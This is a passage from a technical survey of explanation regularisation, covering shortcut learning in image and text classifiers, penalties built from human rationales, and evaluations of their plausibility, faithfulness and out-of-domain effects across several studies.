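Deleting the words reduced false positives about as much as the stronger penalty did, but the classifier then missed more hateful posts. This makes sense, because "like you should not be allowed to vote here" could be addressed to anyone once "Muslims" is deleted. The penalty lowered precision on Gab from 69.9% to 64.3% at α = 1.

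Replacing the neighbouring words also seems to matter. A simpler penalty, which blanks out the word but leaves its real neighbours in place, discourages the classifier from using the word even where the context makes it relevant. This penalty reduced the share of articles wrongly flagged to 10.6%, but F1 on Gab was only 64.1%.

For classifiers trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the stronger penalty lowered false positives from 7.7% to 4.6%, while deletion lowered them only to 7.5%. The penalty did not reliably help classifiers recognise hate on an unfamiliar site. With α = 1, F1 fell from 42.8% to 39.2% for a classifier trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, but rose from 53.8% to 56.8% when the two sites were swapped.

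Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with the original code and got weaker results. On the news articles, the penalty with α = 0.1 lowered false positives from 29.5% to 25.4%, which is less than the typical variation between runs. Deletion lowered them to about 16%. For the Stormfront classifiers, the penalty with α = 1 raised false positives slightly, from 8.1% to 9.1%. The penalty still had higher recall than deletion on Gab, at 66.2% compared with 56.0%. The evidence that the penalty finds more hateful posts than deletion is therefore better than the evidence that it prevents as many false alarms.

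The researchers chose the articles for the news test using the same 25 words that they penalised, so the test can't show whether the classifier overreacts to a group missing from the list, such as the Roma.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a widely used archive of skin images. Nearly half of its benign images show a coloured patch next to the lesion, and none of its malignant images do. Some papers describe the patches as bandages and others as colour calibration charts. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used heat maps and found that a network trained on the archive treated a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign.

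The researchers specified that patches should have zero importance. They found the patches automatically, using a program that divided each image into regions of similar colour and selected those that differed strongly from what they called a typical Caucasian skin tone. This method could mistake dark skin for a patch, so it would need changing for patients with a wider range of skin tones.

The penalty uses contextual decomposition, which scores a whole group of features at once. For a chosen group, it splits the network's output score into two parts:

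output score = β + γ

β is the group's contribution, and γ is everything else. The software starts from the input and makes this split at every layer, carrying both parts forward until it reaches the output. The result includes interactions within the group. Suppose one unit in the network detects an edge by subtracting the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour, and outputs zero if the answer is negative. If the values are 3 and 2, the unit outputs 1. By itself the first pixel would contribute 3 and the second 0, which add up to 3. Scoring the two as a group gives the correct contribution, 1.

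The explanation loss is the absolute difference between β and a target value, which is zero for the patches. It doesn't require gradients of gradients, so it needs less memory than the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. The researchers could also start from a network already trained on everyday photographs and adjust only its last layers. But effects that depend on the patch and the rest of the image together can end up in γ, which the explanation loss doesn't include.

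The table gives averages over three runs, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, patch images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

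The new penalty gave the best results, but the gains were small, and leaving the patch images out of training produced more than half of the improvement in F1. The gradient penalty did worse than no correction. That comparison is not quite fair, because memory limits meant the researchers had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and could not search more widely for good settings.

The archive contains no images of a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, so none of these tests covers this case, which is the most dangerous one. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, created such images by pasting patches into 361 malignant images. An ordinary classifier flagged 88.6% of these lesions as malignant before the patches were added and 19.1% afterward.

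Nauta and colleagues then tried a different correction, replacing the patches in the training images with generated skin and retraining the classifier. Pasted patches now lowered the share of malignant lesions it caught from 83.9% to 51.2%. This was a large improvement, but the classifier still missed about half of the cancers when patches were added. Filling the same areas with generated skin did not cause a similar drop, so the patches themselves caused it. They suggest that the retrained classifier responded unpredictably because it had never seen a patch. If so, it might help to paste patches into malignant training images too, as CAIPI would do by varying the irrelevant feature. They didn't test Rieger and colleagues' penalty this way, so these results don't show how well it would protect a patient with a patch beside a tumour.

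Rieger and colleagues also used their penalty to change how a network combines features. In one set of handwritten digits, each digit had its own colour in the training images, and the colours were inverted in the test images. A single pixel shows colour but not shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0% (guessing would give 10%), while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. The network still relied heavily on colour.

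The target for a feature's importance can also be something other than zero. In one experiment, a network predicted whether US defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not, the ordinary network wrongly labelled 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high-risk. Hiding race from the network changed these rates only to 44% and 23%. Training it to give race and its interactions more importance lowered them to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy. As with group names in hate speech, removing the sensitive feature was not the best way to stop its misuse.

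### The gel around the leaves

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* reports a shortcut that the researchers found in their laboratory data. They cut discs from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a leaf-spot fungus, and placed them on agar, a nutrient gel. They photographed the discs with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. A network trained on these images distinguished healthy from infected samples with 99% accuracy.

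This seemed too good, since about half the infected samples had no visible spots. The researchers computed heat maps with Grad-CAM and grouped similar ones together. For healthy samples, the network relied on large areas of the leaf. For infected samples, it relied on the gel, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the gel around infected leaves reflected light differently.

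A plant biologist examined the predictions and heat maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers therefore marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant in every image. They trained the network with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but applied it to the last image-processing layer instead of the pixels.

They had no photographs of leaves without the misleading gel, so they edited the test images. One version replaced the background with the average colour of the training backgrounds at each wavelength, and the other used the average of the whole training images, including the leaves. The table gives balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on healthy and infected samples, so guessing gives 50%.

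| Test images | Labels only | With the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The correction lowered accuracy slightly where the shortcut still worked and raised it where the shortcut was gone. This is good evidence that the network's decisions changed, although the size of the gain depends heavily on how the researchers filled in the background. After the correction, the heat maps also concentrated on the leaf, but they are weaker evidence because the researchers had chosen the penalty's strength by looking at them.

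The correction failed for a second network, which received only ordinary colour images. Its accuracy on the original test images fell from 89% to 87%, and its heat maps still included the background at every penalty strength the researchers tried between 0.1 and 1,000. The hyperspectral network had been able to switch to signs of disease that lay mostly outside the wavelength range of the colour images.

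The team studied trust separately, in an online experiment with 106 people. Participants saw tiny black-and-white images instead of plants and did not correct anything. They knew the right rule, that an image is positive if its two top corners are white, and watched a simulated AI's accuracy rise to 100% over 30 images. One group saw only predictions and correct labels. The other two groups also saw highlights, which settled on the two correct corners for one group and on the wrong pixels for the other.

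The group shown wrong highlights reported significantly less trust than either other group, and did not become significantly more confident that the AI had learned the right rule as its predictions improved. Correct highlights did not significantly increase trust compared with no highlights. The study therefore shows that people notice bad reasons behind correct answers when the rule is simple and they know it. It did not measure whether biologists trusted the plant classifier more after the correction.

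### Using a vision-language model to mark images

A rule about skin colour or leaf edges works only if a program can find the regions it describes. At the 2026 conference CVPR, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, presented a way to delegate this step to a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. An expert writes a short description of each class, such as what an arthritic knee looks like, and the system then works as follows:

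1. It selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts tend to produce confident predictions.
2. An attribution method scores the pixels of each image, and the software groups the ones that support the prediction into a few regions, typically seven.
3. The vision-language model receives the image, the regions, the correct label and the expert's description. It describes what each region covers and whether that is relevant to the class.
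4. A second model, or the same one with different instructions, turns each answer into "relevant" or "irrelevant".
5. The irrelevant regions become marks for the gradient penalty, and the classifier trains further on a mixture of marked and ordinary images.

One test used 1,000 knee X-rays. The researchers had added a hospital tag, the letter L or R, to half of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Tags appeared in 56% of the images chosen because the classifier was confident about them, compared with 25% of images chosen at random. When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the regions, accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose by 16 percentage points, and overall accuracy did not fall. Discarding images until the groups were balanced helped the worst group even more, but it lowered overall accuracy considerably and required a record of which images had tags.

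The worst group gained more when the marks were more accurate. When GPT-4o marked a region as irrelevant, it was right about the tag 87% of the time. A smaller version was right 42% of the time, and the worst group gained only 9 points. The newer GPT-5 was always right, and the worst group gained 20 points.

The method also raised worst-group accuracy on ISIC skin images without lowering overall accuracy. The researchers used a version of the data whose test set included some malignant lesions with patches. The vision-language model usually marked everything except the lesion, including shadows and reflections that nobody had mentioned.

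Koebler and colleagues asked 18 people with data science backgrounds to check the results. The participants agreed with the model's choice of irrelevant regions 88% of the time, and 86% of the time they judged that the classifier's heat maps matched their expectations better after training. They were familiar with medical images, but the study does not describe them as doctors. The method also requires experts to put their knowledge into words, which can be difficult if they recognise a disease by experience.

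### One general rule compared with many explanations

These studies are good evidence that a penalty can put human knowledge to use, but weaker evidence of the value of reviewers' explanations of individual cases. The hate speech researchers wrote a list of words, and the skin researchers wrote a colour rule. The biologist looked at individual predictions but gave the same answer for every image. By contrast, Zaidan and colleagues used passages highlighted in each film review, and the students in the REMOTE experiments explained particular Gab posts.

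Teso and colleagues describe EluciDebug, an email-sorting system that shows which words led it to classify a message as work or personal. The user can raise or lower the importance of a word for all future messages. In a study, this helped people understand the system and adapt it to their needs more quickly.

A general rule takes much less work than annotating individual examples, and it treats every example consistently. *ER-Test* (2022) compared highlights on individual texts with general lists of positive and negative words for sentiment classification. Neither changed accuracy much on the original dataset. On three unseen datasets, most of the models trained with either did significantly better than models trained on labels alone, and the lists sometimes beat the highlights. The researchers suggest that highlights carry more information specific to the original dataset.

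A word list suits sentiment classification because "terrible" is negative in most reviews. The fraud reviewer's note, however, was about one customer and would be wrong as a general rule. None of the four main studies tested corrections that depend on the individual case.

### Shortcuts that nobody knows about

Most of these shortcuts were already known. Other researchers had reported that toxicity classifiers overreact to words like "gay", and that skin classifiers use the coloured patches. Koebler and colleagues added the hospital tags themselves. Knowing about the shortcuts helped the researchers write the rules and choose the test data, but a developer who doesn't know about a shortcut wouldn't have this help.

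Looking at a classifier's explanations may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, none of the three kinds of explanation helped people detect the problem. Heat maps did not help even with the warning. The only effective method measures a network's dependence on a concept the user names, and it worked only for visible shortcuts.

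Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations mathematically and found that, on images without the shortcut, a faulty network's explanations did not reliably differ from a normal network's. Heat maps also sometimes highlighted a tag that the network did not depend on. A reviewer who acted on such a map would be correcting a fault that did not exist. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

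The plant researchers discovered their model's shortcut with heat maps, but the suspiciously high accuracy had given them a reason to look. The gel also surrounded every leaf, so it was visible in any image they inspected. A tag that appears on only a few X-rays is much easier to miss.

A rule that specifies where the real evidence is, such as on the leaf or the lesion, can also cover shortcuts that nobody has identified, because training can penalise the classifier for using anything else. In the ISIC images, for example, Nauta and colleagues noticed that erasing ruler markings sometimes made their classifier less likely to predict cancer, and rulers are more common in images of malignant lesions. A penalty on coloured patches would not correct this, but a penalty on everything outside the lesion could, unless the ruler overlaps the lesion.

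## What rationale training changes in the model's attention

Many studies of text classifiers evaluate rationale training by whether the model's attention weights match the words that people highlighted. Such a match is easy to produce, and it doesn't establish that the classifier uses those words to choose the label, because information about other words can reach the final layer by routes that the supervised weights don't reflect.

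### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how closely a model's attribution scores match what people marked as evidence, and faithfulness is how accurately the scores describe what the model used. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures of both, which later studies adopted, and provided seven text datasets with human highlights.

In the comment "Muslims like you should not be allowed to vote here", the moderator highlighted "Muslims" and "should not be allowed to vote", seven words in all. Suppose a classifier's six largest attention weights fall on "Muslims", "you", "not", "allowed", "vote" and "here". Four of these are among the moderator's seven, so precision is 4/6, recall is 4/7, and token F1 is 0.62.

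Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words that both selected by the number that either selected, here 4/9, or 0.44. IoU F1 counts a match only when this ratio exceeds 0.5, so the comment contributes nothing. If the weight on "you" had fallen on "should" instead, the ratio would be 5/8 and the comment would count as a full match, although token F1 would rise only to 0.77. A small shift in attention can therefore change IoU F1 a lot. (DeYoung and colleagues' version compares separate passages; for short comments, researchers can compare all the selected words at once, as here.)

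To measure faithfulness, software deletes words and runs the classifier again:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the high-scoring words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(high-scoring words alone)

Here p is the probability of the label that the classifier chose for the whole text. Suppose the classifier gives "remove" a probability of 0.90 for the whole comment, 0.30 without the six words, and 0.85 for the six words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. If the scores are faithful, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low.

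Neither measure is exact. As with contrast examples, the classifier may be reacting to the broken text that deletion leaves. The size of the drop also depends on the classifier's initial confidence. DeYoung and colleagues call how to measure faithfulness an open question.

An attribution method can be faithful without being plausible. If a classifier removes every comment that contains "Muslims", a faithful method will put nearly all the score on that word, and token F1 will be only 0.25. A method that spread the score over all seven highlighted words would have a much higher F1 but would hide the classifier's reliance on one word.

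DeYoung and colleagues found a case of this divergence on MultiRC, a dataset of questions about short passages. They applied several attribution methods to the same trained network. They measured agreement with people by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when the words people highlighted rank above the rest and does not depend on a cut-off. They averaged comprehensiveness over deletions of different sizes.

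| Source of the scores | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 |
| Random numbers | 0.186 | 0.029 |

Attention matched people's rationales most closely, but deleting the words with the most attention affected the answer barely more than deleting random words. In some cases one method did best on both measures, as LIME did on e-SNLI's sentence pairs.

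A perfect plausibility score is an unrealistic target because people disagree about which parts of a text count as evidence. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority, the average F1 was 0.80 on film reviews and 0.62 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

### Supervised attention on HateXplain

Annotators labelled the HateXplain posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERT on these posts with the attention loss described earlier, which supervises a single attention head. That head's IoU F1 rose from 0.019 without the loss to an average of 0.539 over five runs with it. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, rose only slightly, from 0.671 to 0.682.

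The table compares their model with three earlier ones. HateXplain trained two of these in 2021, an ordinary BERT and BERT-HateXplain, which uses its own form of attention supervision. BERT-MRP, from 2022, first learns to predict hidden parts of the annotators' highlights and then learns the labels. Subgroup AUC measures how well a model ranks toxic posts that mention a social group above normal posts that mention the same group.

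| Model | Macro F1 | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Subgroup AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary BERT | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.762 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.807 |
| BERT-MRP | 0.699 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.815 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | 0.714 |

The new model's attention is by far the most plausible as measured by IoU F1. Its comprehensiveness is 0.030 lower than ordinary BERT's, so there is no sign that the words with the most attention came to matter more to its decisions. The difference is also too small to show that they came to matter less, since comprehensiveness varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.019.

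Even the gain in plausibility depends on the measure. On AUPRC, which has no cut-off, the supervised attention scored 0.753, below ordinary BERT's 0.778. Ordinary BERT already tended to rank the highlighted words above the others. The penalty seems mainly to have concentrated the attention enough to pass the IoU threshold more often.

The subgroup AUCs of 0.714 and 0.762 come from different research groups, so the gap between them is weak evidence that supervision made the model less fair. Supervision made almost no difference when Eilertsen and colleagues tested their own BERT both ways in the same series of runs, scoring 0.717 without the penalty and 0.712 with it. One of the improvements they report is also much smaller when measured against their own BERT. They suggest that supervision helped the model recognise harmful posts about protected groups, because it ranked toxic posts about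 a group above normal posts that mention no group with an AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.757 for ordinary BERT. Their own BERT had already reached 0.817 without the penalty.

The choice of head or layer made little difference. Eilertsen and colleagues supervised each of the 12 heads in one layer separately, and IoU F1 ranged from 0.528 to 0.551. When they supervised the average attention of a whole layer, it ranged from 0.523 to 0.541 across the six layers they tried. Macro F1 stayed between 0.665 and 0.687 in all these experiments. They present this as evidence that the method is robust, but the results would also fit a classifier that could reach the same decisions wherever the supervised head attends.

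Two of their examples show how little an attention map can reveal about a decision. One post likens admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop, and the correct label is "hate speech". Supervision moved the attention to the words of the metaphor and raised the probability of "hate speech" from 7% to 39%, but the model still chose "offensive", at 60%. In a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, the supervised head put 99% of its attention on the slur, and the model correctly labelled the post normal. The attention weights didn't show whether the word counted for or against removal.

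BERT-HateXplain changed in the opposite way, with its subgroup AUC rising from 0.762 to 0.807 while its attention matched the highlights no better than before. Explanations from LIME, which the training did not guide, also matched no better, with an IoU F1 of 0.118 for ordinary BERT and 0.112 for BERT-HateXplain. BERT-MRP had the best macro F1 and subgroup AUC of the four models, but an IoU F1 of only 0.141. Highlights can apparently improve a model's decisions without making its attention look more human. But the comparison includes no measure of variation for the three older models, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

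### Moral rationales

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of attention loss with different highlights. The data are 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese comments from politicians' Instagram pages, half of them offensive. Two experts assigned each comment up to three moral labels, such as harm, cheating or betrayal, and marked the words that justified each label. The idea is that moral judgements depend less on particular insults than ordinary highlights do, so they may carry over better between cultures.

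The table gives the results for detecting hate speech with BERTimbau, a version of BERT for Portuguese.

| Measure | Labels only | With moral rationales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macro F1 | 0.903 | 0.911 |
| IoU F1 | 0.761 | 0.836 |
| Token F1 | 0.846 | 0.896 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.173 | 0.153 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.066 | 0.043 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.938 | 0.930 |

Plausibility rose again, and the other changes were small. Accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.1%, a difference of six comments in the test set of 700. Comprehensiveness fell, which means that deleting the selected words changed the decision slightly less than before, though Vargas and colleagues describe the fall as a sign of more concise explanations. Sufficiency, the other measure of faithfulness, improved.

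On a second task, predicting the moral labels themselves, comprehensiveness rose from 0.845 to 0.906 and token F1 from 0.725 to 0.966. In this task the highlights explain the label the model predicts, whereas in the first task they explain a related judgement. That may be why faithfulness and plausibility rose together, but one pair of models is not enough to confirm this.

A classifier can have very plausible attention while making almost useless decisions. A multilingual version of BERT trained on labels alone classified about 53% of the comments correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Yet its attention had an IoU F1 of 0.819 and a token F1 of 0.883, both higher than BERTimbau's without rationale supervision.

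The scores also can't be compared between studies, because each study compared attention with its own set of highlights. Vargas and colleagues conclude that moral rationales give better alignment by comparing their result with the IoU F1 of 0.716 that Eilertsen and colleagues obtained on the same comments. But BERTimbau's IoU F1 without any supervision was 0.761 in one study and 0 in the other, so most of the difference between the two studies' results has nothing to do with the training method.

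### Satisfying the penalty in one layer

If the penalty changes which words a classifier uses, attribution methods that were not used in training should also detect the change. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a language model, to classify film-review sentences from the SST dataset as favourable or unfavourable, and repeated each experiment with 15 random seeds. The highlights came from a rule that selects words using SST's existing annotations.

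They call the attribution method inside the loss the guided one. In the main experiment it was the attention of the top layer, the layer just before the classification. They checked the trained models with four other methods:

- Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of each word reaches the top.
- Input-times-gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient.
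- ALTI follows each word's contribution through the attention calculations of every layer.
- DecompX does this for the network's other components as well, here including the final classification step.

ALTI and DecompX did best in a separate test of faithfulness, which makes them good independent checks. The table gives the plausibility of each method's scores on held-out SST sentences, measured by AUC on a scale of 0 to 100, where random scores would give 50.

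| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Top-layer attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |

Guidance more than doubled the plausibility of top-layer attention but hardly changed attention in the lower layers. According to DecompX, the model relied on the highlighted words no more than before. ALTI's score rose by 5.5 points, but the other methods' scores didn't change.

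This is possible because every layer of a transformer mixes information between words. By the top layer, the representation at the position of "superb" may contain information about "December" as well. A small example with two layers shows the effect:

1. In the lower layer, the position of "superb" takes 60% of its new content from "December" and 40% from "superb".
2. In the top layer, the summary position that feeds the classification gives all its attention to the position of "superb".
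3. The attention loss compares only the top layer's weights with the highlights. The whole weight is on "superb", so the penalty is zero.
4. The classifier still receives the information about "December" and can use it to choose the label.

Rollout would detect this. Multiplying the weights along the path gives "December" a score of 0.6 and "superb" a score of 0.4. (The actual calculation also allows for the fact that each position keeps part of its earlier content. That is another route around the penalty, since the summary position can collect information about "December" in a lower layer and retain it.)

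Nothing in training favors removing "December" from the lower layers if the word helps predict the labels. Changing the top layer's weights lowers the explanation loss without raising the label loss, so it is the easier solution.

The HateXplain comparison includes a similar case in a simpler network that reads words in sequence. Attention supervision raised the token F1 of the network's attention from 0.369 to 0.506, but raised the token F1 of its LIME scores only from 0.386 to 0.407.

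### Forcing the whole network to comply

Guiding a method that covers all the layers should close these routes. Ferreira and colleagues tried this with rollout and with input-times-gradient, at first with almost no effect. Guiding rollout raised the plausibility of its own scores only from 27.9 to 28.7. The explanation loss stayed at 0.064, although training on that loss alone could lower it to 0.032. The researchers had chosen λ, the weight of the explanation loss, by how well the model predicted labels. Larger weights lowered the explanation loss but raised the label loss, which increased more steeply for rollout than for top-layer attention.

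They then made a low explanation loss a requirement, by minimising the label loss only among models whose explanation loss was below a limit. They set this limit close to the lowest explanation loss they had reached. In the table, "added penalty" is ordinary guidance and "required" is this stricter version. The DecompX column gives plausibility on held-out SST sentences, and the others give macro F1 in per cent. All the models were trained on SST, so the last four columns are out-of-domain tests.

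| Training | DecompX | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, added penalty | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Attention, required | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, added penalty | 58.6 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Rollout, required | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
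| Input-times-gradient, added penalty | 58.0 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Input-times-gradient, required | 61.3 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Training the model's top-layer attention to match the highlighted words changed little besides that attention. Its plausibility score reached 87.6, while the DecompX score fell slightly. Applying the same requirement to attention rollout changed the whole network. The DecompX score rose by 18 points, and reliance on the highlighted words also increased by every other method's measure, but F1 fell by 1.4 to 3.3 points on all five test sets. Applying the requirement to input-times-gradient scores hurt performance more, partly because training was unstable, and F1 on Movies varied greatly between runs.

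The models that relied most on the words people find relevant did worst on new data. This is a serious problem for the usual explanation of why rationale training works, which is that classifiers do better on new data because they rely more on those words. Across individual runs, neither plausibility nor F1 on SST predicted which models would do well on Movies, and neither did plausibility on the new data. A developer therefore can't use a plausibility score to choose the most robust model.

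The experiment doesn't show that relying on relevant words is itself harmful. Highlights usually leave out some of the evidence. Zaidan and colleagues, for example, found that the unmarked parts of film reviews were very informative. A model that has to rely almost entirely on highlighted words may lose that evidence, and a milder requirement might not do the same harm. The learned reliance on relevant words also carried over only partly to new data. On 50 Yelp reviews that the researchers annotated, the rollout requirement raised the DecompX score from 59.5 to only 65.5.

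Ferreira and colleagues also tested only sentiment, with a single language model, and did not deliberately add a shortcut to the data. Ignoring the unmarked text could have helped if it had contained a strong shortcut that failed in the new data.

### The case for ordinary guidance

Adding attention guidance as an ordinary penalty raised average F1 on all four out-of-domain datasets, by 2.1 points on Movies and by 0.2 to 0.7 points on the others. Rollout and input-times-gradient guidance also raised all four averages, though usually by less. A developer who cares only about performance on new data has some reason to use the penalty, regardless of how it affects the model's reliance on particular words.

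Much of the improvement came from having fewer bad runs. Some of the 15 models trained on labels alone did poorly on Movies. With attention guidance, the standard deviation of F1 scores fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points on Movies and from 1.0 to 0.4 on Yelp. The penalty seems to have made training less likely to produce a model that generalises badly, without greatly improving the models that were already good. The study does not establish how. Any extra loss term can change the course of training, so a fair test would compare real highlights with random ones.

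### Checking decisions by changing one feature

Comprehensiveness relies on an attribution method to choose which words to delete. A more direct check is to change only the suspected shortcut, as in the speed test in the fraud example. If replacing "December" with "March" in a film review lowers the probability of "favourable" from 0.90 to 0.60, the classifier is using the month, even if all its top-layer attention is on "superb".

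Ravuru and Srivastava automated this check in UNMASK. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the training data.
3. The software looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. It keeps the pattern if the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label more often there than on examples without the pattern.
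4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving their correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model labels the edited text without seeing the original label.
5. The software compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. It concludes that the classifier uses the pattern if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than three percentage points.

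The researchers applied this to BERT and to RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, after training both on sentence pairs. Of ten patterns associated with a label in the data, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. The table shows four of the ten. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the pattern is present, and the last three columns describe the effect of removing the pattern.

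| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average drop for BERT | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 13 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 8 points | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10 points | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7 points | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

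The last pattern is the earlier example of a strong correlation that neither model seemed to use, but the evidence for this is limited. The test had only 27 edited pairs, and BERT's probability did fall by an average of seven points. The researchers estimated that a test this small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it may have missed a real one.

A control experiment used film reviews, where words such as "terrible" and "superb" are strongly associated with the labels. Removing these words while preserving the opinion changed BERT's predictions by less than one percentage point on average. None of the 13 word patterns tested counted as a shortcut under the check, because the classifier could still detect the opinion from the other words in the edited reviews.

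The effects were much larger for toxic comments. Removing religious terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points on average, although the edits were supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. But the software usually removed several patterns from a comment at once, so the religious terms contributed at most 43 points. When it removed one pattern at a time, it still confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT.

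The check depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer examined 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. An edit can still change the style or length of a text along with the suspected feature. UNMASK also misses any shortcut that a short program can't express, such as a topic or a writing style. Tao and Shokri's tests on new drawings avoid the editing problem, but the task must be simple enough for the researcher to construct the test images.

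The same edited pairs can test whether a correction worked. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's final layer on groups of examples balanced so that the confirmed patterns no longer predicted the labels. The average shift caused by removing a pattern shrank by 62%, so the model still relied on the patterns to some extent. They did not test a classifier trained on rationales. For one with supervised attention, measuring this shift would be more informative than comparing its attention with the highlights again, because changing the attention weights alone would not improve the result.

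## When rationale training improves accuracy, and what it costs

Training on reviewers' highlights makes some text classifiers more accurate and others less. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured how often each happens by testing one method on 14 tasks with four small language models. For each task, they trained each model three times on labels alone and three times with an attention loss on the model's last layer. The table gives relative changes in F1, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 counts as 10%.

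| Model | Tasks with an average gain | Consistent gains | Arguments on familiar topics | Arguments on new topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 | +1% | +14% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 | +1% | −3% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 | −7% | −7% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 | −1% | −3% |

A gain counts as consistent here if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above zero. With only three runs, these intervals are rough. In six other combinations of model and task, the whole interval lay below zero, so guidance consistently hurt performance almost as often as it consistently helped BERT and Pythia combined.

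The last two columns come from a task where the classifier decides whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. BERT's F1 on new topics rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.82 it reached on familiar ones. A classifier can do well on familiar topics by learning which words tend to appear in arguments about them, but those words help little on a new topic. The highlights cover the argument itself, and training on them seems to have helped BERT learn patterns that also apply to new topics.

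Pythia and GPT-Neo did not improve on this task. They process text from left to right, so their representation of each word depends only on that word and earlier ones, and Kamp and colleagues had expected attention guidance to work less well for such models. Processing order can't be the whole explanation, because ModernBERT processes text in both directions, as BERT does, and its average on new topics also fell.

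The study's largest percentage gain was on HateXplain, the hate-speech dataset, where guidance raised ModernBERT's F1 by 22%, from 0.50 to 0.61. This gain is also less impressive than it looks, because BERT reached 0.66 without any highlights.

### Why a good reason may not help

One of two explanations Kamp and colleagues suggest for the missing gains is that the rationale is redundant, because the model already relies on the marked words. In one of their tasks, the classifier decides whether a sentence names a person, and the highlight is the name. BERT's F1 was 0.97 with labels alone, so rationales could improve it only slightly.

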